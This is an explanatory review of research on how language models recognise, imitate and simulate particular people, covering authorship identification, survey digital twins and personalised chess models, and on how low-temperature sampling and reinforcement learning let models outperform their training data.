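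Without such clues, or a list of candidates, even an agent with web search may do badly. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, asked an agent based on GPT-4.1 to list 20 possible authors for each of 1,000 news articles. The list included the real journalist for only 1.2% of the articles. When the agent had a database of journalists and samples of their work, the figure rose to 78.1%. So most of the useful information about these journalists was in the database, not in the model's weights or easy to find by searching. Newer models than GPT-4.1 may do better.

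### Writers with a large public record

In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument, April 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that Claude Opus 4.7 could name her from text she had never published. She gave it the first 125 words of a column about a Ukrainian television series. Claude named her, while ChatGPT and Gemini named other well-known writers. Claude also identified her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. She had turned off the chatbot's memory, and a friend got the same result on another computer.

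Other writers had similar experiences. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel. The forum post *claude knows who you are* reports that Opus 4.7 also recognised less famous bloggers from long passages, but failed to recognise one of them from a much shorter passage.

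The model could not have recalled the unpublished passages, so it must have learned something about how these people write, or what they care about, and applied it to new text. This is the best evidence here that a model's weights contain a usable description of particular individuals. But these people have published a great deal under their own names, and the evidence is a set of anecdotes rather than a test on a random sample of writers.

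A model can also guess correctly because it gives a name a high probability before it reads the text. A reader of Kelsey Piper's article pointed out that Piper had often asked chatbots to guess authors and had written about it. A model might have learned that the person asking is often Piper, and need only a slight resemblance in style to name her. Another reader found that Claude kept guessing authors from a list of favourite writers in his account settings. After he deleted the list, it named Piper repeatedly. To measure how much the guesses depend on the writing, researchers would have to count how often a model names the same person for texts by other people.

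Claude's explanations don't help settle this. Piper describes many of them as nonsense, including a claim that effective altruists are known for loving the film she had reviewed. Like Claude's account of how it adds 36 and 59, these explanations may have little to do with how it reached its answers.

Claude failed to identify Piper's friends who had published little under their own names. Given messages that one friend had posted in a private chat group, it named two other members, one of them Piper. Given more passages, it named other mutual friends. Piper thinks that people pick up habits of style from those around them. If so, the model had recognised the group, though Piper's prominence could again explain some of the guesses. In experiments by Wei, Godbole and colleagues, small models that had memorised a person's chats could rarely match the username to a description of that person.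 A model may therefore be trained on an ordinary person's writing without learning much that it can use to recognise them.

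## How well can models reproduce a particular person?

Language models usually reproduce a particular person poorly from a prompt alone. Most fail to imitate an unfamiliar writer's style from samples, and they predict the average answer to a question much better than how one person's answer differs from it. Models trained on a lot of one person's behaviour do better. In chess, adding a short list of numbers for each player to a model shared by all players captures much of what is distinctive about that player.

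### Why reproduction is harder than recognition

To recognise a writer, a model only has to tell one candidate from the others. It can do this by comparing p(text | a), the probability of the text given author a, across the candidates. If it underestimates all of these probabilities by the same factor, even a million, the ratios between them are still correct. A single unusual misspelling may be enough to identify the writer.

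To reproduce a writer, the model has to get the probabilities right for every choice the writer makes. A text that reproduces the writer's misspelling but not their vocabulary, sentence length and jokes is a poor imitation. Errors also build up, because each token the model produces becomes part of the text it continues.

But a model that fails to imitate a writer may still have a representation of them. Mallen and colleagues' experiment with Alice and Bob showed that a model can represent an answer without giving it. An imitation may fail because post-training overrides what a chatbot has inferred about the writer's style, or because the prompt is too vague or contains too few samples.

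### Imitating product reviewers

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested how well six commercial models could imitate Amazon reviewers. They chose the 100 reviewers whose style varied least and took six reviews of about 700 words from each. A model received three of a person's reviews and had to write a new one about a different kind of product. The researchers repeated this with the other three reviews, and tried both a short prompt and a longer one that gave advice on style and forbade copying.

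To score the results, a separate network converted each text into a list of numbers representing its style. The average distance between the lists for two human reviews was 0.197 if the same person had written both and 0.371 if different people had. A cut-off of 0.265 best separated the same-author pairs from the different-author pairs, so an imitation counted as successful if its distance from the samples was below 0.265.

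| Model | Average distance from samples | Successful imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.300 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.377 | 2.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.449 | 0% |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.458 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.484 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.490 | 1.5% |

(The paper prints an overall distance of 0.435 for GPT 5.2 Pro, but its figures for the two prompts average 0.458.)

Claude's imitations were about as far from the samples as a stranger's review would be, and the four lower-ranked models' imitations were further away. The reviewers themselves would have passed easily, because the researchers kept only people whose reviews all fell within the cut-off of one another.

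Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With each prompt, about 700 of its sentences exactly matched a sentence in the samples, compared with 58 matches between the two halves of the reviewers' own work. In one case, it replaced "fitbit" in a reviewer's sentence with "the developers" and left the rest unchanged. Telling it not to copy made little difference. Most of the other models reused fewer of a reviewer's phrases than the reviewer did. People have favourite expressions, so a faithful imitation would repeat some of them.

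Most of the models were better at imitating reviewers with a more consistent style, but not those with a more distinctive one. The researchers used the same style network to measure both consistency and imitation success, which may explain part of the link between them.

These results show what a casual user can get from a chatbot, and more effort may produce closer imitations. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues (2025) in which more strategic attacks with open models successfully impersonated an author up to 78% of the time, as judged by authorship-checking software. Passing this check is easier than reproducing everything about how someone writes.

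### Models trained on a single writer

Training a model on one person's work avoids the effects of prompts and of post-training as an assistant. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2-style network from scratch for each of eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. Each network was trained on about 643,000 tokens of its author's books. They then measured each network's loss on books left out of training, and repeated the experiment with ten random selections of text.

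The network trained on the writing of the book's real author had the lowest loss every time. The method also attributed the fifteenth *Oz* book to Ruth Plumly Thompson, as scholars now do, although the publisher had credited it to L. Frank Baum.

To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers trained new ones on altered text. When they replaced function words, such as "the" and "of", with a marker, the networks still reliably recognised six of the eight authors. They recognised five when only the function words were left, and three when every word was replaced by its part of speech. The networks can therefore recognise an author partly by vocabulary and subject matter, and partly by function words, which have little to do with the subject.

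Attribution can be perfect even if this signal is small. If the right author's network needed only 0.01 fewer bits per token than the others, the difference over a 100,000-token novel would be 1,000 bits, which is overwhelming evidence. The networks also generated text poorly. Their training stopped at a loss equivalent to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens. Eight famous novelists, some born a century apart, are much easier to distinguish than eight reviewers of kitchen appliances.

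This study trained a separate network from scratch on each author. Because the networks share nothing, the study can't show how a general model stores different authors. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on one person's text, is closer to how a general model would be used. Gupta and Ishihara cite two 2024 studies that found it effective for personalised writing. But fine-tuning gives the model new information about the writer, so its success doesn't show that the model already represented that person well.

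### Simulating a thousand interviewees

Predicting a person's answers tests how well a model captures what they think, separately from their style. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 adults in the United States for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, took a personality test and played games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated the surveys and games.

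In the paper's revised version, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 information about a person and asked it to answer a question as that person would. They withheld the person's answer to that question and removed survey questions that substantially overlapped with the interview.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
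| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing a person's age, sex, politics and similar facts made the model almost no more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. With both the interview and the survey, it closed two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the person's own consistency. This is good evidence that a model can use what it reads about an individual.

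How accurate the simulations seem depends on the baseline. The 2024 version reported that they predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers when asked again. On that scale, giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% in the newer results.

The model seems to have relied more on what people said than on how they said it. When the researchers reduced the interviews to bullet points, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. The interviews included the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring it in about another four in ten. For example, the model could infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. That inference applies general knowledge to a fact about one person, and would work for any other full-time student.

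Decision trees, a much simpler method than a language model, also did this well. After training on other participants' answers to the same questions, they predicted 72.6% of a participant's answers correctly from demographics and the other survey answers. A smaller language model trained in a similar way and given the full interviews reached 75.2%.

The interviews did not help the model predict people's choices in the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey, 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.28 for predicting the average choice every time. People's own choices two weeks later differed by only 0.21, so they were consistent enough for better predictions to be possible. The simulated players chose the option that would earn them the most money more often than real players did. What people say about themselves may reveal little about what they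 do when money is at stake, or the model may fail to connect the two.

### What digital twins miss

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got weaker results with "digital twins", models that simulate specific people. Each twin's prompt contained one person's answers to over 500 questions on topics including personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms and luxury goods, with 164 outcomes in total.

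The twins' accuracy averaged 0.748, where 1 is a perfect match. The model scored 0.746 with only demographic information and 0.734 with no information about the person, while random answers scored 0.629. So nearly all the accuracy came from predicting what people in general would say. A stricter measure is the correlation between predicted and actual answers across people on a single question, which is high only if the model correctly predicts who will answer higher than whom. It averaged 0.20 for the full twins and 0.15 with demographics alone.

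Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed these data and three other collections by splitting each answer into parts:

answer = question's average + person's general tendency + person's response to this question + noise

In an invented example, people rate a policy 60 out of 100 on average. Ana usually rates things 5 points higher than other people do. She likes this policy 12 points more than that tendency would predict, and today she happens to answer 3 points higher than usual. Her rating is 60 + 5 + 12 + 3 = 80. A model that answers 60 for everybody misses everything particular to Ana, but may still have a small average error.

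In all four collections, predicting each question's average answer was 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100 more accurate than using the language model. To measure the other parts, Ahn and colleagues used a survey that had asked 2,058 people some of the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Of the variation around the averages, 6.4% came from people's general tendencies, 54.8% from their stable responses to particular questions and 38.8% from noise. The model recovered about a third of the general tendencies but only a tenth of the stable responses to particular questions. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of those stable responses, so most of what the model missed was not random.

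The twins' predictions did contain some information about the particular person each twin was meant to simulate. Peng and colleagues' predictions explained 4.4% of the variation, but almost none when Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions to other participants. The records contained more information than the model used. A simple regression on the same records explained 9.0%, although it had the advantage of training on other people's answers to the same questions.

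The two groups of results conflict less than they seem to. Park and colleagues asked about politics, religion, family and work, which their interviews and surveys had covered from other angles. Peng and colleagues chose new topics, many of them far from anything in the person's record. They also used an older model, so some of the difference may come from later improvements in models. But in Ahn and colleagues' tests, changing the model or the prompt, or fine-tuning on human answers, never recovered most of the person's particular responses.

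### Chess models of individual players

Chess provides far more data about one person than a survey can, and every move is a choice for a model to predict. These studies don't use language models, but their models also have to combine what people share with what distinguishes them.

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, started from Maia, a set of networks that predict the moves of human players at various skill levels. They trained a separate copy further on the games of each of 400 amateur players. The copies predicted 4 to 5 percentage points more of their player's moves than the Maia network closest to that player's level. The benefit depended on the amount of data:

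| Games by the player | Nearest Maia network | Personalised network |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

When trained on 1,000 of a player's games, the personalised network did worse than the common one, probably because it fitted those games too closely. Starting from random weights instead of Maia's also lowered accuracy. Most of the information needed to predict a player's moves therefore applies to other players too.

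A small difference in prediction accuracy is still enough to identify a person when there are many moves. If a player makes 40 moves a game, an advantage of 5 percentage points gives 200 extra correct predictions over 100 games. The researchers used 100 games to pick the right player out of 400, and were correct 98.3% of the time. Using only the player's serious mistakes raised this to 98.9%. So these players make distinctive mistakes, like the writer who drops carries, and a model that predicts only good moves would miss those mistakes.

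Some of this success comes from players' favourite openings. When the researchers ignored each game's first 30 half-moves, the success rate fell to 55%, though this also left fewer moves to judge by. The personalised networks predicted moves better throughout the game, including in positions absent from their training games, so they had learned more than a list of openings.

### Two hundred and fifty-six numbers per player

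In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) used one chess network for all the players instead of training a separate one for each. They kept its 15.7 million parameters fixed and added a set of small adapters, which are adjustable parts that change the network's calculations. All the players share the adapters, and each player has a list of 256 numbers that determines how to mix them.

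Across 47,864 players, this system matched 59.0% of moves on average, compared with 54.4% for the common network alone. Its accuracy was within 1% of that of separately trained networks. Given 100 games by one player, it identified that player among the 47,864 in 94.4% of cases.

Sharing a common network saves space, as in the earlier example of 10,000 writers who share one procedure for addition. A separate full network for every player would need about 750 billion parameters. The common network, the adapters and all the lists together need about 33 million, less than one twenty-thousandth as many.

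The lists also behave like adjustments along shared dimensions. Averaging two players' lists produced a style between theirs, and moving gradually from a weak player's list to a strong player's produced steadily stronger play. To model a new player, the researchers could fit only the 256 numbers, without changing the network or adapters. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes a related method that first matches a new player to similar known players. The method gained more than 1.9 percentage points from 20 games.

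However, the common network had no information about who was playing, so part of the gain from 54.4% to 59.0% may reflect general skill. The adapters also added five million parameters, which could have helped with every player. General models of players have also improved. *Amadeus* (2026) reports an accuracy of 57.1% for Maia-3, though on a different set of games.

Matching 59% of a player's moves also does not show how much of the player the system has captured. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises this measure for ignoring the natural variability of human decisions. A player may choose different moves in the same position on different days. Without a measure of how often players repeat their own choices, such as the repeated surveys provided, it is unclear how much of the other 41% any model could predict.

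### Simulated people are too alike

If a model relies mainly on what people have in common, its simulated people should vary less than real people do. Ahn and colleagues found this in three of their four collections, where the spread of the model's answers to a typical question was between 49% and 63% of the spread of human answers. Park and colleagues got 70% with demographic prompts and 87% with the interview and survey. Their simulated people were also too consistent. A simulated conservative, for example, is too likely to be conservative about everything. A single dimension accounted for 43% of the variation in answers with demographic prompts and 24% with the interview and survey, compared with 14% among real people.

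Different models produce distinguishable text even when they imitate people. Gupta and Ishihara had six models imitate 100 people and trained classifiers to tell which of the models, or a person, had written a review. The classifiers were right about 87% of the time. They most often confused GPT 5.2 with GPT 5.2 Pro, which come from the same company. Each model kept its own habits. Grok, for instance, used the word "Compared" unusually often.

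Post-training might cause the lack of variety, since it trains a model to play one character, but the evidence is mixed. In Ahn and colleagues' fourth collection, the spread of GPT-3's answers was 99% of the human spread. This fits the explanation, because GPT-3 predates OpenAI's chatbots. But the comparison covers only four questions about politics, and the people and prompts differed from those in the other collections. Park and colleagues report that GPT-4o, a chatbot model, also showed little narrowing with demographic prompts, while Claude Opus 5.5 showed more. A fair test would give the base and chatbot versions of one model the same questions about the same people.

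More varied answers don't necessarily make a model better at reproducing individuals. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers raised the spread of its answers from 63% to 93% of the human level. But it became worse at matching answers to the right people, as the share of variation it explained through people's particular responses fell from 4.3% to 1.7%.

### Small adjustments or detailed portraits

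The chess results are the clearest evidence that small adjustments to a shared model can capture a good deal about an individual. Omi and colleagues built the sharing into their system, so the results don't show that a network would develop this arrangement on its own. A language model trained on everybody's text has no separate list of numbers for each writer, and might store some writers in more detail than others.

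Prompted language models also seem to make only small adjustments, along a few broad dimensions. In Ahn and colleagues' study, the model explained 13.4% of the variation through people's particular responses on ten questions about policy support, but only 0.4% on 29 questions on other topics, although people's responses to those were nearly as stable. A person's politics affect many policy questions at once, so a model can learn the connection from other people, but there is no similar connection to learn between liking jazz and disliking coriander.

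A person's unrelated preferences are more like rare facts than like a habit such as dropping carries, because a model has to learn them one by one. If a writer drops carries, a model can predict their answer to every sum by making one adjustment to the shared procedure for addition. The training text contains enough to learn someone's preferences only if they wrote a great deal or other people wrote about them. Even for such people, Claude's ability to recognise Kelsey Piper's unpublished work does not show that it could have written it.

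## How can a model reason better than the people it learned from?

A language model can outperform everyone whose text it learned from by leaving out their random mistakes, by answering each question as people who know the subject would, or by combining knowledge that no single writer had. Reinforcement learning can improve it further, because it rewards correct answers whether or not a person would have given them. In ordinary training runs, most of this improvement seems to come from making better use of what the base model could already do. In some controlled experiments, models have also learned to combine skills in ways the base model almost never managed.

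A model might do better than the best of the people it learned from if it extracts what their work has in common, but not if it can only copy individuals. Doing better than people doesn't by itself prove that a model has learned shared reasoning, though, because a model of one careless writer can do better than that writer just by leaving out the careless mistakes.

### The commonest answer

A program that samples from a model's predictions in effect picks a writer at random and answers as that writer would. If every writer is equally likely to answer every question, the average score is the average of the writers' scores, which can't exceed the best writer's. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove this and show how a lower sampling temperature can raise the score above the best writer's.

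At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a temperature near 0 almost always gives the most probable answer. Suppose 40% of chess players find the best move in a position and 10% choose each of six other moves. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities, which gives 0.16 for the best move and 0.01 for each of the others. Rescaling then makes the chance of the best move 0.16 / 0.22, or 73%. In a second position, 55% of players make the same mistake and the other 45% find the best move.

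| Temperature | Best move, when errors are scattered | Best move, when 55% share one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 31% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

More players find the best move in the second position, yet the model ends up always getting it wrong because the best move isn't the most common one there. Lowering the temperature therefore removes errors that differ from person to person and makes a sufficiently common misconception appear more often. For example, it would remove a careful writer's occasional failure to carry a digit, but not a mistake about fractions that most people make.

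The first column would be the same for a single player who finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the six at random. So a model can also do better than the only person it learned from, if that person's mistakes are random.

### Chess models trained on weaker players

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on records of games from Lichess, a free chess site. They trained each model only on games by players rated below a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next character of the record. Their training data did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

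At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. This is a large gain for the first model, since by the usual formula a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% against them. At a temperature of 1, neither model exceeded its limit.

The gain came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Its moves matched a strong chess program's first choice only 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. The model still missed the best move most of the time, but it probably made fewer of the blunders that decide games between weak players.

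The model limited to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training data lacked diversity. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players in the 1500 dataset did choose less varied moves than players in the other two datasets. But this compares only three datasets, and since the other two models also stopped at around 1500, the network itself might be unable to play better than that.

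Describing low temperature as a majority vote also leaves out some of what the model does. After about 15 moves, most positions occur only once in the data, so there is no majority to take. The model has to work out what players would do in a new position from what they did in similar ones, which requires patterns that hold across games and players. Removing errors therefore depends on some shared structure. But Zhang and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of new abstract reasoning, or of solutions that no human expert could devise.

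### Knowledge that no single writer had

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish removing errors from two other ways a model can surpass its training data, which they call skill selection and skill generalisation. They tested all three with a large set of invented facts about fictional people and places. They trained a language model on short paragraphs written by simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs about them.

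In the test of error removal, each expert knew as few as 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts got more than 80% of the facts right at a temperature of 0, but at a temperature of 1 its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

Skill selection can work even at a temperature of 1, because people write more about what they know. In an invented example, a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about medicine 30% of the time, and a doctor has the opposite scores. Each averages 60% over both subjects. If the lawyer writes 90% of the text on law and the doctor writes 90% of the text on medicine, a model that imitates the text is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of the time. If each wrote half the text on each subject, the model would be right 60% of the time. In the mixture formula, the subject changes p(a | text), the probability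 of each author given the text.

Selection can therefore correct a misconception that most people share, if those people seldom write about the subject. In Abreu and colleagues' study, the experts knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but a model trained on text from enough experts became almost perfectly accurate when the experts wrote mainly about what they knew.

Skill generalisation lets a model answer questions that no single expert could. For example, one writer may know who taught a composer, and another may know where that teacher was born, but neither can say where the composer's teacher was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on the separate facts, plus 80,000 examples of two-step facts that a single expert knew. The model answered 34% of the questions that required facts from two experts, compared with 20% for a simple guess based on which words tend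 to occur together. Varying the wording of the separate facts raised the model's score to 37%, and letting it write out the intermediate step raised the score to over 60%.

So a model can combine what different people know, though this one did it poorly when it answered without writing out the steps. It recalled single facts almost perfectly, so the failures came from combining them. Once the model writes down the teacher's name, each remaining step is a question that some expert could answer. Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme leaves out the discovery of entirely new skills. Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning can lead to such discoveries.

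### Many attempts at one problem

In the usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes several attempts at a problem and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Nobody needs to have written a solution, so the model could in principle find reasoning that appears in no human text. But if the model never solves a problem, training has no successful attempt to reinforce.

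Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly draws out what the base model can already do. They compared base models with their trained versions using pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

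An invented example with two problems, A and B, shows how this can happen. The base model solves A in 10% of attempts and B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 60% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate with one attempt rises from 5.5% to 30%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model would almost certainly solve A and have a 92% chance of solving B, for a pass@256 of 96%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

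Yue and colleagues found that a base model could also solve nearly all the 2024 AIME problems that its trained version solved. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, training a base model on reasoning written by a stronger model raised its success rate however many attempts it was allowed.

A correct answer in one of a thousand attempts may be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to some of the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 school maths problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems, at least one solution was valid. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) reply that reinforcement learning encourages correct reasoning and reduces lucky guesses, an improvement that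 counting correct final answers would not reveal.

The choice of problems matters too, because a test can hardly show whether training has taught a model anything new if base models can already solve nearly all of it. *MATH-Beyond*, by Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, reports that existing base models can solve nearly every problem in two popular maths tests, including AIME 2024, within 1,024 attempts.

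### Combining skills by trial and error

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided familiar tests by inventing functions that change strings of letters. For example, if *f* reverses a string and *g* doubles its last letter, *f* turns "cat" into "tac", and *g* turns "tac" into "tacc". Their model first learned each function separately. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions then taught it to combine functions in pairs it had not trained on and in longer chains. The ability also carried over to a different task whose basic skills the model already had. Ordinary next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

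An accompanying post by Yuan and colleagues reports that reinforcement learning on single functions improved those skills but not the ability to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found much the same in maths, where models that had mastered two skills separately nearly always failed when a problem required both. Some of the negative results may therefore come from training that never rewarded combining skills.

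Later studies of larger models also found that the choice of training problems matters. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters solved 40% of three-part problems after reinforcement learning on ordinary problems, and 69% when the training included two-part ones. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 58% and 78%. However, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain steps only if earlier training had included two-part examples. Without those examples, reinforcement learning had no effect, even though the model had the separate skills. It is still unclear how much experience of combining skills a base model needs beforehand.

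Models can also find some new combinations harder than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a given set of numbers. The models learned to solve problems with larger sets and to arrange the operations in ways they had not seen in training, but some arrangements remained difficult even when they needed no more levels of calculation than easier ones.

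To see exactly what reinforcement learning adds, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a puzzle in which a small transformer shortens a string of letters step by step until one letter is left. They generated all its pretraining data, so they knew which steps it had seen, and they could check every step it wrote. If the rules allow it to replace "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", it can turn "bae" into "bc" and then "bc" into "a". Going straight from "bae" to "a" is a valid shortcut, but the pretraining data did not include that step.

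The model had only 256 tokens for each solution, too few to solve the harder puzzles with the original steps. The pretrained model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest puzzles. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such puzzles within 16 attempts. It first got better at the original steps, then began to use shortcuts after about 5,000 rounds of training. By 12,500 rounds, it used shortcuts that combine two steps into one more often than the original steps.

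Training the model only on its own successful solutions improved it faster at first, but the gains then levelled off. That method copies everything in a successful solution, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. Reinforcement learning also compares successful attempts with failed ones on the same puzzle, so it discourages steps that occur more often in failures.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model procedures it did not learn in pretraining. However, the hard puzzles were hard because of the token limit, so the model had to learn to compress known steps rather than reason in an entirely new way. Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar shortcuts when they trained Qwen3-4B, a general language model, to simplify logic circuits. The late gains also fit the argument of ProRL, a 2025 study they cite, that long training can make a model solve problems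 its base version couldn't solve even in many attempts.

### A few different decisions

If reinforcement learning only made likely answers more likely, sampling at a low temperature or a similar method should have the same effect. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this on 120 AIME problems with another version of Qwen3-4B, whose success rate reinforcement learning had raised from 10.0% to 19.3%. They sharpened the base model's distribution over whole solutions, which favours solutions that are likely overall instead of choosing the most likely token at each step. This helped on easier problems but did not consistently help on AIME. The sharpened model also repeated itself more often, so part of the failure may come from the sampling method.

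They then let the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%. The base model can do most of the reasoning itself once another model has chosen a few tokens for it. But it would not reliably have chosen those tokens, and each one affects the rest of the solution.

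The mixed method also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. So the higher accuracy does not seem to require the loss of variety that Yue and colleagues observed.

Other work suggests why both sides have good evidence. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total hid the gains. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) attributes this to a reliance on the base model's existing features, which change little during training. The model improves mostly on easy problems, and when it learns hard ones, it tends to forget easy ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the model is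 most likely to lose problems the base model rarely solves, and proposes protecting them during training.

The stage at which reinforcement learning starts may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning improved success with both one attempt and 32 attempts when it started directly from a pretraining checkpoint. The paper suggests that models already trained on worked solutions to the same questions have less left to discover.

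For short training runs, the evidence still favours Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got right only after training. Given up to 64 attempts at each, the base model had solved all of them. Much of the improvement came from formatting answers correctly, with a smaller gain in reasoning after longer training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise concludes that training changed what a model wrote but not how it represented arithmetic errors.

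### Rewards from a coin toss

Some models improve even when the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards and raised its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards can't teach a model which reasoning is correct, so the model presumably had most of the ability already.

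The proposed explanation for the gain is a side effect of the training method, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. This limit tends to strengthen habits that are already common in the model, in this case reasoning in the style of computer code. A model without a helpful habit would gain nothing, and Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

Memorisation is another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the test problems had leaked into the training data. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a test without leaked problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. If this explanation is right, random rewards may have helped the model retrieve memorised answers rather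 than reasoning skills.

The size of the gain is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise this and other studies for comparing trained models with poorly prompted base models. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, gives the disputed starting score as 49.4%, compared with 64.3% in other evaluations. With the higher starting score, both gains would shrink, to about 6.5 points for random rewards and about 14 for correct ones.

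*Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unsettled, partly because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes using random rewards to test what a model can already do, since any improvement must come from the starting model and its prompts. For the wider dispute, the result is more a reason for caution about familiar tests than a measure of how much reinforcement learning can teach.

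### How much credit belongs to human text

If a base model solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts, picking out the successful attempt takes log₂(1,024), or 10 bits of information, which a program that checks answers can supply. The solution may be thousands of tokens long, and the rest of the information in it comes from what the base model learned in pretraining. By this measure, when reinforcement learning only makes a solution more frequent, most of that solution comes from human text.

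The calculation doesn't show that a person had ever written such a solution. The base model may have combined steps from many writers, as Abreu and colleagues' model did with facts. It also gives less and less credit to pretraining as successes become rarer. For the 32 puzzles that Abdulsalam and colleagues' pretrained model never solved, human text could at most explain the basic steps, and the reward would explain how the model learned to merge them. (In their experiment, even the basic steps came from a computer program.)

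Credit is harder to assign when a model learns from another model's reasoning. The other model may have found its methods through reinforcement learning, in which case the first model learns them from text that no person wrote. Yue and colleagues' comparison suggests that learning from another model's reasoning can extend a model's abilities more than its own trial and error does.

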